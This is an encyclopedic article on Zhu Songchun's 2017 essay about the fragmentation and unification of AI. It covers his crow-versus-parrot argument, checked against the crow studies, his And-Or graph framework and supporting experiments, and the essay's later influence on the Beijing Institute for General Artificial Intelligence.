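# Zhu Songchun's 2017 essay on the state, tasks and unification of artificial intelligence

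## What the essay is and how it judged the AI of 2017

"浅谈人工智能：现状、任务、构架与统一" ("A Brief Discussion of Artificial Intelligence: State, Tasks, Architecture and Unification") is a Chinese essay of about 40,000 characters that the computer scientist Zhu Songchun wrote in the autumn of 2017. Zhu argued that artificial intelligence (AI) had split into fields whose researchers ignored one another's work, that the popular methods of the time made machines good at mimicry but gave them little understanding, and that the fields were about to reunite.

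Zhu grew up in rural Hubei and entered the University of Science and Technology of China in 1986. He had put physics on his application, but an older brother, worried about jobs, changed it to computer science without asking him. He took his doctorate at Harvard in 1996 under David Mumford, a Fields medallist who had given up algebraic geometry to study vision and the brain. From 2002 he taught statistics and computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He specialized in computer vision, the part of AI concerned with working out what an image shows from its pixels. Physics remained his model of a finished science, and much of the essay makes sense only as the work of someone who wants AI to be unified as Newton unified physics.

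### Origin and editions

The essay began as a talk Zhu gave on 24 September 2017, the last lecture of a course on human–machine interaction at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *UCLA朱松纯: A Cognitive Architecture for Human-Machine Teaming* (马上科普尚尚, 2017), a blog post published three weeks earlier, carried his abstract, which already contained the thesis that AI "is entering an era of big integration" and needs one way of representing knowledge across its fields. A stenographer and a doctoral student turned the two-and-a-half-hour talk into a first draft. Zhu then reworked it for 视觉求索, a WeChat account whose editors, fellow researchers, had been pressing him for an overview. He says he finished in late autumn, and he mentions news from October, which puts publication in the last months of 2017.

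Zhu says he wrote the essay to broaden the perspective of graduate students and young researchers, give curious readers a survey of the frontier, and correct some factual misunderstandings among the public and the press. Of its eleven sections, four cover the state of AI, its goal, its history and a proposed framework, six each cover one field, and the last is about how AI could become a science. A record of the audience's questions follows.

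An English edition, Zhu's *AI: The Era of Big Integration*, appeared in 2019 or later, since it mentions the Turing Award for 2018. It has the same eleven sections but is glossier and more cautious. It adds a preface, a list of honours and the slogan "AI ≠ big data + computing power + deep learning". It also drops the opening jokes about journalists and adds the futurist Ray Kurzweil to the gallery of pioneers. Some claims changed in translation. Zhu wrote in Chinese that adding other people to a robot's test course makes the problem two orders of magnitude harder, but in the English edition it "would more than double" the complexity. Asked how far off real AI is, he answers in Chinese that it is not that remote, and in English that "we are close to our goal".

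### Six fields and a dynastic analogy

The six fields are computer vision, natural language (including speech and dialogue), cognition and reasoning, robotics, machine learning, and game theory combined with ethics. Zhu groups game theory with ethics because he regards ethical norms as equilibria, stable patterns of behaviour that people settle into when they compete and cooperate.

Zhu explains how the fields split through an analogy with early Chinese history. The Zhou dynasty ruled loosely through vassal lords. As its authority declined, a handful of strong states dominated the Spring and Autumn period (roughly the eighth to the fifth century BC). In the Warring States period that followed, seven larger states annexed their neighbours until one of them, Qin, conquered the rest in 221 BC.

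Zhu compares the era of logic in AI to China's Zhou dynasty. For about thirty years from 1956, researchers such as John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon tried to write knowledge down as logical statements and to reason by searching through them. Zhu admires the elegance of this work but complains that it was never connected to the real world. He notes that the standard handbook of knowledge representation has over a thousand pages but is only a ten-megabyte file, because it contains no pictures of anything real, while his own slides for the lecture were nearly a gigabyte.

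In the 1980s the logic-based order in AI collapsed. Vision, language, cognitive science, machine learning and robotics split into separate fields with their own conferences and journals, while a few people stayed behind to work on game playing and common sense. Zhu compares the five fields to the powers of China's Spring and Autumn period. By the mid-1990s they had all independently adopted probability and statistics, which allowed them to exchange ideas and later move into each other's areas. Vision had merged with machine learning early on, and by 2017 it was also merging with language, cognition and robotics. Zhu likens this stage to the Warring States period, with six contenders instead of the historical seven. He advised his own vision students to "grab territory" before researchers from other fields took theirs.

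Someone in the audience asked when AI would reach its Qin, the dynasty that unified China. Zhu replied with two proverbs that suggest opposite answers. In one, a rider's horse dies before it reaches a mountain that looked near, and in the other, something that seems to be at the edge of the sky is right in front of you. He added that the people in the world working on a unified framework could perhaps be counted on one hand.

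In Zhu's view, the split mainly harmed researchers' ability to see AI as a whole. The older generation with a broad outlook had mostly died or retired, and the younger one had trained inside a single field, or a single problem such as face recognition. He blames this for the confusion he saw in universities and companies, which the media then amplified. In the English edition, he also writes that the years of separation brought "relatively few breakthroughs". This is hard to reconcile with his own history, in which the separate fields flourished and found the statistical methods on which everything later rests. The claim in the Chinese version, that the fields grew strong separately and lost sight of each other, is better supported.

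### Hype, deep learning and leaderboards

Zhu wrote the essay at a time of official enthusiasm for AI. Tang (2020) notes in *On the next decade of artificial intelligence* that China's State Council issued a national AI plan in July 2017, and that AI entered the report to the Communist Party's congress in October. Zhu complains that publicity and policy had outpaced understanding. He had seen a news report call an American machine-learning professor the "founding patriarch" of AI, though the professor was a newborn when the field began in 1956. On the car radio, he heard two presenters describe how Facebook's computers had invented a private language and an engineer had saved humanity by pulling the plug. He concludes that most people who write about AI do not understand it, and that their stories become more exaggerated with each retelling until they frighten even the researchers.

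He also objected, on more technical grounds, to treating deep learning as the whole of AI. Deep learning means training a neural network with many layers. Each layer consists of simple units that multiply the numbers they receive by adjustable weights, add up the results, apply a simple function to the sum and pass on the output. To build a face recogniser, engineers feed the network labelled photographs, use a "loss function" to measure how wrong its answers are, and work backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error slightly. They repeat this many times. The engineers don't write rules for what a face looks like; whatever the network learns is stored in its weights, of which there may be hundreds of millions.

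Zhu treats deep learning as one school within machine learning, which is one of six fields of AI, so for him calling it AI is like mistaking a provincial city for the country. His classification was correct, but it does less to explain why so many people made the mistake. In the English edition, Zhu credits deep learning with breakthroughs in image recognition, speech transcription and translation, which belong to different fields on his list. Others were also asking how far the method would go. In May 2017, a conference panel in Beijing, whose transcript appears in 活动家's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017), debated whether big data plus deep learning could lead to general AI. One of the panellists, Luo Jiebo, was an editor of 视觉求索.

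Zhu criticises his own colleagues most sharply, for 刷榜 (literally "brushing the board"), which means working one's way up a leaderboard that ranks programs by their score on a public set of test data. He dates the problem to about 2008, when dataset contests began to dominate CVPR, the main conference in computer vision. He says entrants usually download somebody else's published code, tune it, add larger modules and submit the result. He says he told the organisers early on that Chinese students and companies would fill the top places, and that they did. He writes that leaderboards had become the "national ball game" of Chinese AI, ahead of table tennis. He also recalls a research manager at a Chinese company who boasted of beating the best American universities. Zhu replied that the company's opponents were two students, and that it could not have competed if they had not shared their code.

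He thinks this harms people who want to isolate a small problem and understand it, as a physicist would. Reviewers reject such papers and demand results on the big datasets. One of his own submissions, on how two families of statistical models turn into each other, received two votes of "strong reject" and one of "reject", though the conference accepted it anyway. Zhu therefore has a personal stake, but he was also an established figure in the field. He was a general chair of CVPR in 2012, and in 2005 he had started one of the earliest large image-labelling projects, in Hubei. He also uses test results to support his own work. To show that his laboratory's system for answering questions about video was better than its rivals, he reports that it led in the tests of the American defence research agency, DARPA. Comparison on a common test is useful to people with new ideas too, and Zhu's objection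 is to a field that accepts no other evidence.

### The robots that people steered

Zhu's main example of the state of robotics was another DARPA test, the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge. They were held in June 2015 at Pomona, near Los Angeles, with two million dollars for the winner. Robots had to drive a vehicle to a mock disaster site, get out, open a door, close a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble and climb stairs. A team from the Korean institute KAIST won. Zhu watched from the stands with his students and was impressed until he learned how the robots were controlled. He writes that students behind the scenes did the perceiving, deciding and moving, using a separate interface for each step. A hand missed a door handle by a centimetre because a remote operator had misjudged it. A robot that misplaced a foot fell over because the student in charge had no sense of its balance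 and could not react in time.

This account is right about the division of labour but overstates the details. Human operators supplied most of the understanding, recognising what mattered in the scene and choosing what to do next. But DARPA deliberately interrupted the data link while the robots were indoors so that no team could steer every movement by hand. Several teams, including MIT's, had the operator mark an object such as a valve in the sensor data and let the software plan the motion. Controllers on the robot handled balance, so a fall was not simply the result of a student reacting too late. Zhu also says that the course was fixed in advance and that the teams had practised it. That is true of most of the course, but one of the eight tasks was a surprise that changed between the two days. His Chinese text says the actions were "basically" under remote control, while the English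 edition omits the qualifier and says all of them were.

The correction does not change his diagnosis. The operators supplied what Zhu calls common sense, the basic physical and social knowledge that people use most often and that helps them acquire the rest. He regarded its absence as the greatest obstacle in AI, and he looked to the crow, which has a very small head, for proof that it could be overcome.

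### The crow and the parrot

A parrot that hears a phrase often enough will repeat it. Zhu compares this with the chatbots of 2017, which produced sentences from patterns in large amounts of text without connecting the words to objects, people or causes. Crows are birds of about the same size, and he thinks them far cleverer. (The parrot is a figure of speech here. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot, Alex, to name colours, shapes and small quantities.)

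His example is a wild crow in a Japanese city that has found a nut it cannot break, even by dropping it from the air. The crow discovers that cars will crush a nut left on the road, but eating it in traffic is dangerous, and a mistake would be fatal. Watching near a junction, it notices that cars and people sometimes stop, and it works out how the traffic lights, the crossing, the pedestrian signal and the movement of cars depend on one another. It then picks a wire directly above a crossing, possibly at a different junction from the one it watched, in which case it trusts the same causes to hold in a new place. It drops the nut, waits for a car to run over it, then waits for the pedestrian light and walks out to eat while the traffic is stopped.

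Zhu draws three lessons from the crow. It is fully autonomous, perceiving, reasoning, learning and acting without human control. It needs little data, since it has no teacher and no millions of labelled examples, and, in the English edition's words, "has only one chance at life". It also uses little power. Its brain is less than one per cent the size of a human brain and, by his figures, uses 0.1 to 0.2 watts, compared with 10 to 25 for ours. Zhu concludes that nature already contains a solution to the problem that had defeated the world's best laboratories, and that research should look for "crow" intelligence, though he grants that the parrot kind can make money. The same idea underlies the slogan of the essay's fourth section, "small data for big tasks", which Zhu says he had been advocating for years.

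Ornithologists have long disputed whether crows do any of this. The dispute goes back to 1974, when Maple's *Do Crows Use Automobiles as Nutcrackers?* described a crow in Davis, California, that dropped a walnut on a street and came back after several cars had passed. The nut appeared intact in a rear-view mirror.

Cristol, Switzer and colleagues (1997), in *Crows Do Not Use Automobiles as Nutcrackers*, went back to the same town to test the idea. If crows use cars, they should bring nuts to the road more often when a car is coming, and leave them there when they fly off. The team compared 200 short periods with an approaching car against 200 matched periods without one. Crows arrived with walnuts 13 times in each condition, and dropped nuts 16 times with a car coming and 19 times without. Of the birds that flew off, 13.6 per cent left the nut behind when a car was approaching and 18.5 per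 cent when none was, the opposite of the prediction. No car ran over a walnut in any of the 200 periods. The counts of arrivals and drops are small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect, but they show no sign of one. The crows were using the hard road surface to crack nuts, and the cars just happened to be there. Cristol and colleagues advised against citing the story as evidence of avian intelligence, but allowed that crows elsewhere might behave differently.

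Crows in the Japanese city of Sendai do use cars to crack walnuts. Nihei (1995), in *Variations of behaviour of Carrion Crows Corvus corone using automobiles as nutcrackers*, recorded 43 cases over 21 months. The birds belonged to another species, and their walnuts were very hard or still in the husk, so dropping them often failed. Some crows walked up to a car waiting at a red light and set the nut in front of its wheel. Others left nuts where wheels were likely to pass, moved them if a car knocked them aside, and waited for as long as 35 minutes. Nihei judged the behaviour intentional, and the repositioning is hard to explain otherwise. Later findings in Japan are consistent with this. Ara, Mikami and Mikami (2018), in *Nut-dropping behavior of Carrion Crows in Hakodate City, Hokkaido*, often saw crows use cars at junctions rather than on straight roads. Sato, Yagihashi and Mikami (2024)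 found that crows drop walnuts more often as winter goes on and the nuts become easier to crack.

The core of Zhu's story is sound, but the part about the pedestrian light is not well supported. The English edition credits his pictures to Nihei and Higuchi (2001). *When and where did crows learn to use automobiles as nutcrackers?* does not report crows waiting for a signal to fetch nuts safely. The crows in Sendai used red lights to put nuts down. They were also less careful than Zhu's bird, as Nihei saw crows eating calmly in front of stopped cars and ignoring the horn.

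The history of the habit matters more for the argument. Nihei and Higuchi sent out 679 questionnaires and got 505 back; 112 people had seen crows use cars. The earliest sightings, from 1975, came from a driving school beside a river lined with walnut trees. Instructors there remembered crows dropping walnuts on the practice roads since the 1960s. Nihei and Higuchi suggest that the birds probably happened to see cars crush nuts they had dropped and had time to take advantage of it because traffic was light. The next sighting came thirteen years later, about a kilometre away. After some twenty years the habit had spread over a radius of about five kilometres.

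Zhu dates the behaviour to the 1990s and describes the reasoning of a single bird. The record from Sendai suggests that many birds dropped nuts for years before a lucky accident, and that the behaviour then spread slowly, perhaps by imitation, though nobody had yet traced how one crow learned from another. In two of Nihei's cases, the crows seem to have imitated others unsuccessfully, dropping a nut from a wire onto a spot where no car would ever pass and still waiting for one. This weakens the lesson about data, because a crow in Sendai in the 1990s may have had other crows to watch, and it could try again as often as it liked, since a failed attempt usually wasted half an hour but didn't kill it. One bird might still have learned from very few examples, but no study followed a bird from its first attempt, so the number of trials it needed is unknown.

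The lesson about autonomy mostly holds, because a crow that learns from other crows is still learning without human labels or remote control. The figure for power consumption does not depend on the nut-cracking. If Zhu wanted an existence proof that relied less on a good story, the New Caledonian crow, which makes hooked tools in the wild, would have been a better example.

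## The proposal: one framework for six fields

Zhu builds his framework on two conditions that he thinks explain the crow's behavior. One is a physical world in which actions have regular effects, regardless of what the bird wants. The other is a set of inborn tasks: eating, staying safe and reproducing. These give rise to countless smaller tasks, such as opening a nut. Evolution has also given the bird a value function, which scores states of the world by how much the bird prefers them. Zhu links this function to chemicals in the brain, such as dopamine for pleasure. In the Chinese text, he says that once both conditions are in place, everything else can be derived.

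To build an artificial agent, an engineer has to specify what its body can do and what range of "models" its mind can take on. A model here means the agent's picture of the world, its values and its way of making decisions. Data and tasks drive learning, which moves the agent from one model to another. The agent gets data on which things occur together by watching, and on what causes what by acting. Tasks determine which variables matter. For example, a person who needs to drive in a nail cares how heavy an object is and ignores its colour.

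### Small data for big tasks

Zhu describes the deep learning of his day as "big data for small tasks", because each model needs a huge number of examples to learn a single task. The model can't do anything else or explain its answers, which doesn't surprise Zhu because it was never trained to. He proposes the reverse, "small data for big tasks", in which many tasks shape the system and each needs only a few examples. He prefers to say that tasks shaped intelligence, rather than that labour created man, as Friedrich Engels wrote.

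Zhu's premises support the part about tasks better than the part about data. An agent with many tasks has good reason to learn things that carry over from one to another, such as how heavy objects behave, but the premises don't determine how much experience it needs to learn them. Zhu recognizes this difficulty. An animal can learn from a few examples because it starts life with a great deal already in place, and he asks whether evolution produced that starting point by going through enormous amounts of data and discarding the failures. In Chinese, he answers 有道理, roughly "fair point". He then separates three periods that shape intelligence: aeons of evolution, thousands of years of culture, and the few decades in which an individual learns. He says AI research usually considers only the last. In the English edition, Zhu turns the concession into a question, whether we could reach human-level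 AI by repeating the process "with just a lot of data", and doesn't answer it.

This concession narrows the slogan a good deal, to the last stage of a very long process and to systems that already have the right equipment. Engineers can write that equipment by hand, as Zhu's laboratory largely did. The two premises also don't rule out a machine acquiring it in a long and expensive first round of training, which would be closer to what evolution did.

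### What a picture leaves out

One of Zhu's main examples is a photograph of his kitchen, with his daughter and the family dog in it. A computer receives it as a grid of numbers. A person can tell that there is water in the kettle, though no water is visible, and that somebody stood the ketchup bottle on its cap because it was running low. They may also guess whether the girl is thirsty or tired. Zhu calls these unseen things, including function, physics, cause and intention, the "dark matter" of vision. He takes the name from physics, where ordinary matter makes up about 5 per cent of the universe. He applies the same proportion to vision, saying that the image supplies 5 per cent of our understanding and that imagination and reasoning supply the other 95, though nobody has measured this and it is unclear what one would measure.

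The examples are more convincing than the number. A single photograph doesn't normally show how far away things are, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can look the same. But people build furniture and doors to fit their bodies. A chair seat is about 16 inches high, the length of a lower leg, while a table is about 30 inches and a door about 80. A viewer who recognises the chair can use it to judge the scale of the things around it. In 2002, Zhu and a student, Han Feng, published a method for recovering three dimensions from one image. Zhu recalls that specialists in geometry laughed at it.

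Function helps in the same way. A medieval kitchen and a modern one look different, but people can cook and wash in both, so Zhu wants a computer to classify rooms by inferring what people could do in them. Physics rules out other mistakes, such as interpreting a lamp as hanging from nothing. His criterion combines the two by favoring the interpretation that makes the scene most stable and most useful.

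Zhu borrows Newton's word "fluent" for a state that an action can alter, such as the temperature of water, a person's hunger or the closeness of a friendship. Performing a task means changing a fluent, and understanding an action means working out which fluent it changed and why somebody wanted that change. Zhu compares this reasoning to that of Sherlock Holmes, who needs only small clues because he knows so much beyond what is at the scene.

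### From And-Or graph to parse graph

Zhu represents all of this in one form, the And-Or graph, which is a kind of grammar with probabilities. An "And" node breaks something into parts that must all be present. An "Or" node lists alternatives, each with a probability, and exactly one of them applies. Choosing a branch at every Or node produces a parse graph, which is one interpretation of one situation, much as a grammar of English yields particular sentences. The two kinds of graph are called STC-AOG and STC-PG because they cover space (objects and their parts), time (actions and their steps) and causes (which action changes which fluent).

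Suppose cracking a nut takes an object, a grip and a movement, with four alternatives for each. The graph stores 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 pieces and generates 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways of cracking a nut. With ten parts instead of three, 40 pieces would generate more than a million combinations. If the choices are independent, the probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. For example, if a hammer has probability 1/2, a grip 1/2 and a swing 1/4, their combination has probability 1/16.

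This is why Zhu expects such a system to need few examples. Four well-chosen demonstrations can show all twelve pieces, and the learner can then handle the other sixty combinations without having seen them. This depends on the learner starting with the right parts and on those parts combining freely. Often they don't; people don't swing a saucepan the way they swing a hammer, for example. A realistic graph therefore also has to record which pieces go together, and the learner needs more data to find that out.

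*Joint Video and Text Parsing for Understanding Events and Answering Queries* (2013) shows how the graph helps to interpret evidence. There the And-Or graph supplies the prior probability of each parse graph, meaning how plausible a situation is before anyone looks at the video. By the usual rule of probability,

p(parse graph | evidence) ∝ p(evidence | parse graph) × p(parse graph),

so the best interpretation is one that is plausible in general and also accounts for what the camera recorded. The system parsed video and text together in order to answer questions about who, what, when, where and why.

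General knowledge thus guides how the image is interpreted, from the top down. Zhu complains that the neural networks of the time worked only from the bottom up, from pixels to label. They sent signals downwards during training, but only to correct their weights, not to revise the interpretation of an image. He reports that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, acknowledged this gap in a lecture at UCLA.

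### Tools, chairs and questions about video

The experiment that best fits the slogan is about tools. In *Understanding Tools* (2015), Zhu, Zhao and Zhu gave an algorithm a single video of a person who picked a hammer from ten objects and cracked a nut with it. (The first author is Yixin Zhu, a doctoral student of Zhu Songchun.) The camera recorded depth as well as colour, so software could reconstruct the objects in three dimensions and follow the hand. The algorithm could calculate thirteen physical quantities, including mass, velocity, force and pressure, from the shapes, materials and movements.

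The algorithm then had to identify which quantity mattered. Zhu and colleagues assumed that the person had made a nearly optimal choice. The algorithm generated many other combinations of object, grip and movement, and checked how often they beat the demonstration on each quantity. If the person had wanted the heaviest object, for example, there should not have been a heavier one left on the table. The alternatives beat the demonstration least often on force, so the algorithm selected force. Given a new set of objects, it picked a wooden table leg.

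The numerical tests used three other tasks. Four people ranked the candidate objects, and Zhu and colleagues calculated the correlation between the algorithm's ranking and the human rankings. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The figures in brackets are the correlations when the algorithm scored each object by random uses instead of the best use it could find.

| Task | Ordinary tools | Household objects | Stones |
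|---|---|---|---|
| Chopping wood | 0.48 (0.07) | 0.25 (0.14) | 0.89 (0.20) |
| Shovelling dirt | 0.64 (0.52) | 0.89 (0.32) | 0.14 (0.09) |
| Painting a wall | 0.10 (0.12) | 0.64 (0.11) | 0.20 (0.31) |

Imagining how an object would be used clearly improved the rankings in some cases, such as chopping wood with a stone. For painting, it helped only with household objects, and with stones, random uses matched human judgments better. The study also had only four judges. The essay describes a robot choosing among these objects, but the study compared rankings of scanned objects with human opinion and did not test a robot digging soil.

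"One demonstration" also needs qualification, because the researchers had already given the algorithm the thirteen physical quantities and the formulas that connect them. They had also recorded typical hand poses and arm movements beforehand, and they used existing software to track the body. The algorithm learned from one example which of the thirteen quantities mattered, which is a real achievement but a much smaller one than learning to use tools. The study covered only rigid objects that fit in one hand, which excluded even scissors.

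In the 2016 chair study, *Inferring Forces and Learning Human Utilities From Videos*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues tried to learn what people value. They recorded where people sat in an office and a meeting room. They built a soft virtual body with more than 2,000 points, divided it into 14 parts and gave it seven typical sitting poses. A simulation let the body settle under gravity and calculated the force on each part. For each scene, the system generated over 4,000 other ways of sitting and learned what distinguished the human choice from them.

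When the system considered only forces, it found positions that were physically comfortable, but in some of them the body lay on the desk or hung upside down. The results improved when Zhu and colleagues added the body's position relative to other objects, such as whether it faced the monitor, and they became most natural when the system also included the effort of walking to the seat. People choose a chair partly for what they want to do in it, which supports Zhu's emphasis on tasks. As before, only four people judged the results. The simulation treated furniture as completely rigid and the body as a single uniform material without bones, and some cluttered scenes needed labelling by hand.

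The third piece of evidence is the video system from the DARPA tests. *A Restricted Visual Turing Test for Deep Scene and Event Understanding* (2015) describes a test on long recordings from several cameras, with questions that follow a story line. An outside company, BAE Systems, ran the test. Zhu says that there were over a thousand questions and that other teams could not complete the task. The 2015 paper makes a more modest claim, describing a prototype with "reasonable results". The test was indeed restricted, since the questions concerned a prepared set of videos. The prototype combined separate vision programs, which users could replace with their own. It unified the fields by putting their results in a common format, while each program still did its job in its own way.

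### Other minds and conversation

Zhu describes a mind with the same two structures. An And-Or graph represents a person's general knowledge, and three parse graphs represent their understanding of the present situation, their plans and what they are attending to. An observer can only estimate these, and different observers will estimate them differently. If each of N people keeps an estimate of everyone else, there are N × (N − 1) estimates, or 90 for a group of ten. This count excludes their estimates of what others think about them, which people must make to deceive or to see through a deception.

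For a conversation, Zhu counts five "minds":

- what I know;
- what you know;
- what I believe you know;
- what you believe I know;
- what we know together.

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication covers how to encode a message and get it through a noisy channel. Zhu objects that it leaves out why anyone would send the message and whether the receiver already knows it or cares. Shannon had deliberately set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. In Zhu's account, a message is a fragment of a parse graph, and only someone who shares enough of the rest of the graph can understand it. He concludes that research on language will make little progress without the study of vision and other minds.

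His laboratory tried to combine these abilities in a robot. The robot heard a knock and opened the door to a visitor whose hands were full carrying a cake box. It learned from talking to the visitor that the cake belonged in the refrigerator, and opened the refrigerator door. When the visitor shook a drink can and put it down, the robot inferred that the can was empty, a fluent it could not see, and fetched another. The demonstration involved one room, one visitor and few objects. Zhu acknowledges that doing the same in any setting would be close to matching the crow.

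### Values as a landscape

Zhu wants robots to work out what people value by watching what they choose, on the assumption that people act rationally and aren't pretending. He represents values as a function U that assigns a number to every combination of fluents, accounting for both rewards and costs. The function forms a landscape in which better states are higher, with a crumpled shirt in the valley, a neatly folded one on the summit, and each good fold a step uphill. A robot that has learned this function should be able to fold a shirt it has never seen.

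Such a landscape exists only if preferences are consistent. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Then the heights would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible because U(A) would be greater than itself. Zhu calls such a cycle a "whirlpool". Physicists call a field without whirlpools conservative. Gravity is an example, since the difference in potential energy between two places is the same whichever route one takes between them.

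People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and Zhu assumes only that a person's values are consistent for a certain period. He also considers only values that nearly everyone shares, such as liking a tidy room. This restriction makes the mathematics workable but leaves out most of what people argue about.

Ethics arises when many agents with their own values have to live together. Zhu equates norms with equilibria, which are temporary because a new technology or policy can upset the balance until society settles into another. He again writes each norm as an And-Or graph, because a norm makes some behaviour probable without determining it. A robot should imagine an action, predict how people would react, and go ahead if they would approve.

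This may explain why norms last and why they change, but a robot couldn't use it to judge whether a norm is good. Zhu mentions that Chinese society once forbade widows to remarry, and that in his home region a woman had to keep her shadow from falling on an elder. A robot that followed his rule there would have enforced both customs. In the English edition he compares the rule to Kant's ethics, which is odd, because Kant did not think the rightness of an act depended on onlookers' approval.

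### Learning as conversation

Zhu also applies the model of two minds to learning. A teacher and a student each have knowledge, a way of making decisions and a value function, and information can flow both ways between them. He distinguishes seven modes of learning. Passive statistical learning, the usual method in 2017, fits a model to a large set of data. In active learning, the student asks for the data it needs, and in algorithmic teaching, the teacher follows the student's progress and designs suitable examples. In learning from demonstration, a robot copies a person. "Perceptual causality", which Zhu says he invented, means inferring causes by watching what other people's actions bring about. In causal learning, the learner does the experiment itself. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to learn both what to do and what is valuable.

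He also asks when learning stops, and names this question after Alan Turing's halting problem, though the two are only loosely alike. Turing proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, whereas Zhu asks where two minds settle. They may come to agree or give up on each other, as when a couple divorces or someone leaves a chat group.

Zhu's distinction between inductive and deductive learning bears directly on the claim that everything follows from the two premises. Inductive learning extracts patterns from many examples of behaviour, while deductive learning starts from values and causes and works out how to behave. Zhu's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first studied human games and later did without them. The later version derived excellent play from the rules and the goal of winning, but it played millions of games against itself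 to do so. Deriving behaviour from first principles can therefore take as much data as copying it, even if the machine produces the data itself.

### Newton, Darwin and the missing pieces

Zhu uses physics as his model throughout, and rejects the view, common among prominent researchers in the 1980s, that intelligence is a "bag of tricks" with no unified explanation. Newton showed that one law governs both the planets and falling objects on earth, but physics leaves out the will of living things. Darwin explained where living things' needs come from. A science of intelligence would have to combine the two, with Newton's causes as the first premise and Darwin's values as the second. When Zhu visited Westminster Abbey in 2016, he noticed that the two men's graves are only a few metres apart, and wondered how long it would take to unify their theories.

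Zhu argues that mathematics links physics to human behaviour, because wherever there is a probability distribution there is also a potential energy, and with it fields and forces. This holds for any distribution that gives every state some probability, since taking the negative logarithm of the probabilities gives an energy. Human behaviour can therefore take this form without following a simple law, so the argument proves less than he suggests. Newton's law of gravity works for every pair of masses with a single constant, whereas the chair study had to estimate its values from observations of people sitting down, and those values give no information about how people fold shirts.

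Zhu acknowledges two large gaps. A program of "big tasks" requires a list of the tasks, but he says that psychology and cognitive science have never been able to write down how many tasks people care about or how they relate to one another. Without such a list, it is hard to tell whether a system has covered enough of them.

The other gap is in the common language. In the body of the essay, Zhu says that the And-Or graph can connect with both logic and deep neural networks, but he does not show how. When asked after the lecture which mathematics would unify the field, he said that probability and logic still had to merge with each other and with deep learning. Researchers would need to establish where each kind of model applies and how one turns into another. In his rough account, based on entropy, a measure of randomness, one family of statistical models suits very random patterns, another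 suits very regular ones, and And-Or graphs fall in between. He said that nobody outside his laboratory was working on this and that he had not yet been able to think parts of it through.

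## From the essay to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

When Zhu wrote the essay, his laboratory had already been working on its ideas for about seven years with help from American military funding. The Pentagon's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) pays teams from several universities to work on one problem. A set of slides about Zhu's career, *小时浅谈人工智能* (2022), lists two MURI projects that he led, one from 2010 to 2015 and a joint American and British one from 2015 to 2021. The partners included MIT, Stanford, Yale and Oxford. The first project's title included "knowledge representation, reasoning and learning" for understanding scenes and events, and the second added "joint parsing" and "cognitive reasoning", so the two titles already outlined much of the essay's framework. Zhu's 2016 trip to England, when he saw the graves of Newton and Darwin,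 was for a project meeting at Oxford.

### Dark matter after 2017

Zhu also founded a company, DM Group, whose Chinese name, 暗物智能, means roughly "dark-matter intelligence". The metaphor then became the subject of a long review article, *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020), which took its title from the heading of the essay's section on vision. The first author was again Yixin Zhu, who had led the study of tools, and the twelve authors included Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT.

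The 2020 article divides common sense into five areas: functionality, physics, intent, causality and utility, or what people prefer. The first four were already on the essay's list of dark matter. Zhu and colleagues argue that vision research had concentrated on what is in an image and where it is, while these five areas concern why and how. The essay's section on vision also had five headings, but they included geometry instead of utility, and values came much later, under ethics. Dropping geometry is consistent with the essay, where Zhu had argued that a chair's dimensions follow from its function.

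The article calls for a single system that can perform a wide range of tasks with little training data. Its evidence comes from separate models for tool use, planning, inferring what people value and learning from others. Each model may need little data, but the article does not show that one system could perform all these tasks.

### The move to Beijing

In August 2020, after 28 years in the United States, Zhu moved to China. His friend Mark Nitzberg, who had studied with him at Harvard, asked whether he was sure. Nitzberg recalls in The Guardian's *‘I have to do it’* (2025) that Zhu replied that China was offering "resources that I could never get in the United States".

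Zhu became director of the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). According to Johnson (2025) in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology back the institute. It is a non-profit affiliated with Peking University and Tsinghua University, and it describes its mission on its *About Us* page as "pursuing a unified theory of artificial intelligence". In 2021 each university opened a special class (通班) to train students in general artificial intelligence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the institute chose not to pursue very large language models.

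The 2022 slides state BIGAI's goal in a sentence that repeats the essay almost word for word. Both describe a system capable of autonomous perception, cognition, decision-making, learning, execution and social cooperation, in keeping with human emotions and ethics. The essay calls this system an "intelligent machine", and the slides call it a "general intelligent agent".

Zhu mentioned general AI only in passing in his 2017 essay, where he recalled that deep-learning researchers had at first warned the public that their systems did specific tasks and were not general AI. He called his own goal a "science of intelligence". BIGAI, by contrast, put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its name, and CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the only Chinese laboratory that openly had AGI as its sole mission. The two goals overlap,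 because a machine that could survive by its own reasoning like the crow would be very general. But an institute could build a capable agent without explaining much about intelligence, which a science of intelligence has to do.

The essay also contains no national strategy, and in it Zhu made fun of the news that a newly founded Chinese research academy was going to crush the United States. By 2022, the slides compared Chinese and American strength in AI and quoted China's science minister, who wanted an "ace force" of scientists to embody the will of the state. CSET reports that Zhu, in statements to state bodies, compared BIGAI to "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era program that produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. In 2023 he joined China's top political advisory body and proposed giving AI the same urgency as a nuclear weapons program. He was addressing the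 people who pay for the institute, which may account for some of the language.

### CUV: architecture, skills and values

BIGAI's theory describes an agent by three components. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which has Zhu as one of its six authors, defines them.

- C is the cognitive architecture: the modules of the agent's mind, the connections between them and the way they exchange information. It includes the ability to model other minds.
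- U is a set of "potential functions", which represent skills such as recognizing an object, understanding a sentence or planning a movement.
- V is a set of value functions, which represent urges, preferences, social feelings and benefits to the agent or its group.

Each possible combination of the three is a point in a mathematical space, and an agent's life is a path through that space.

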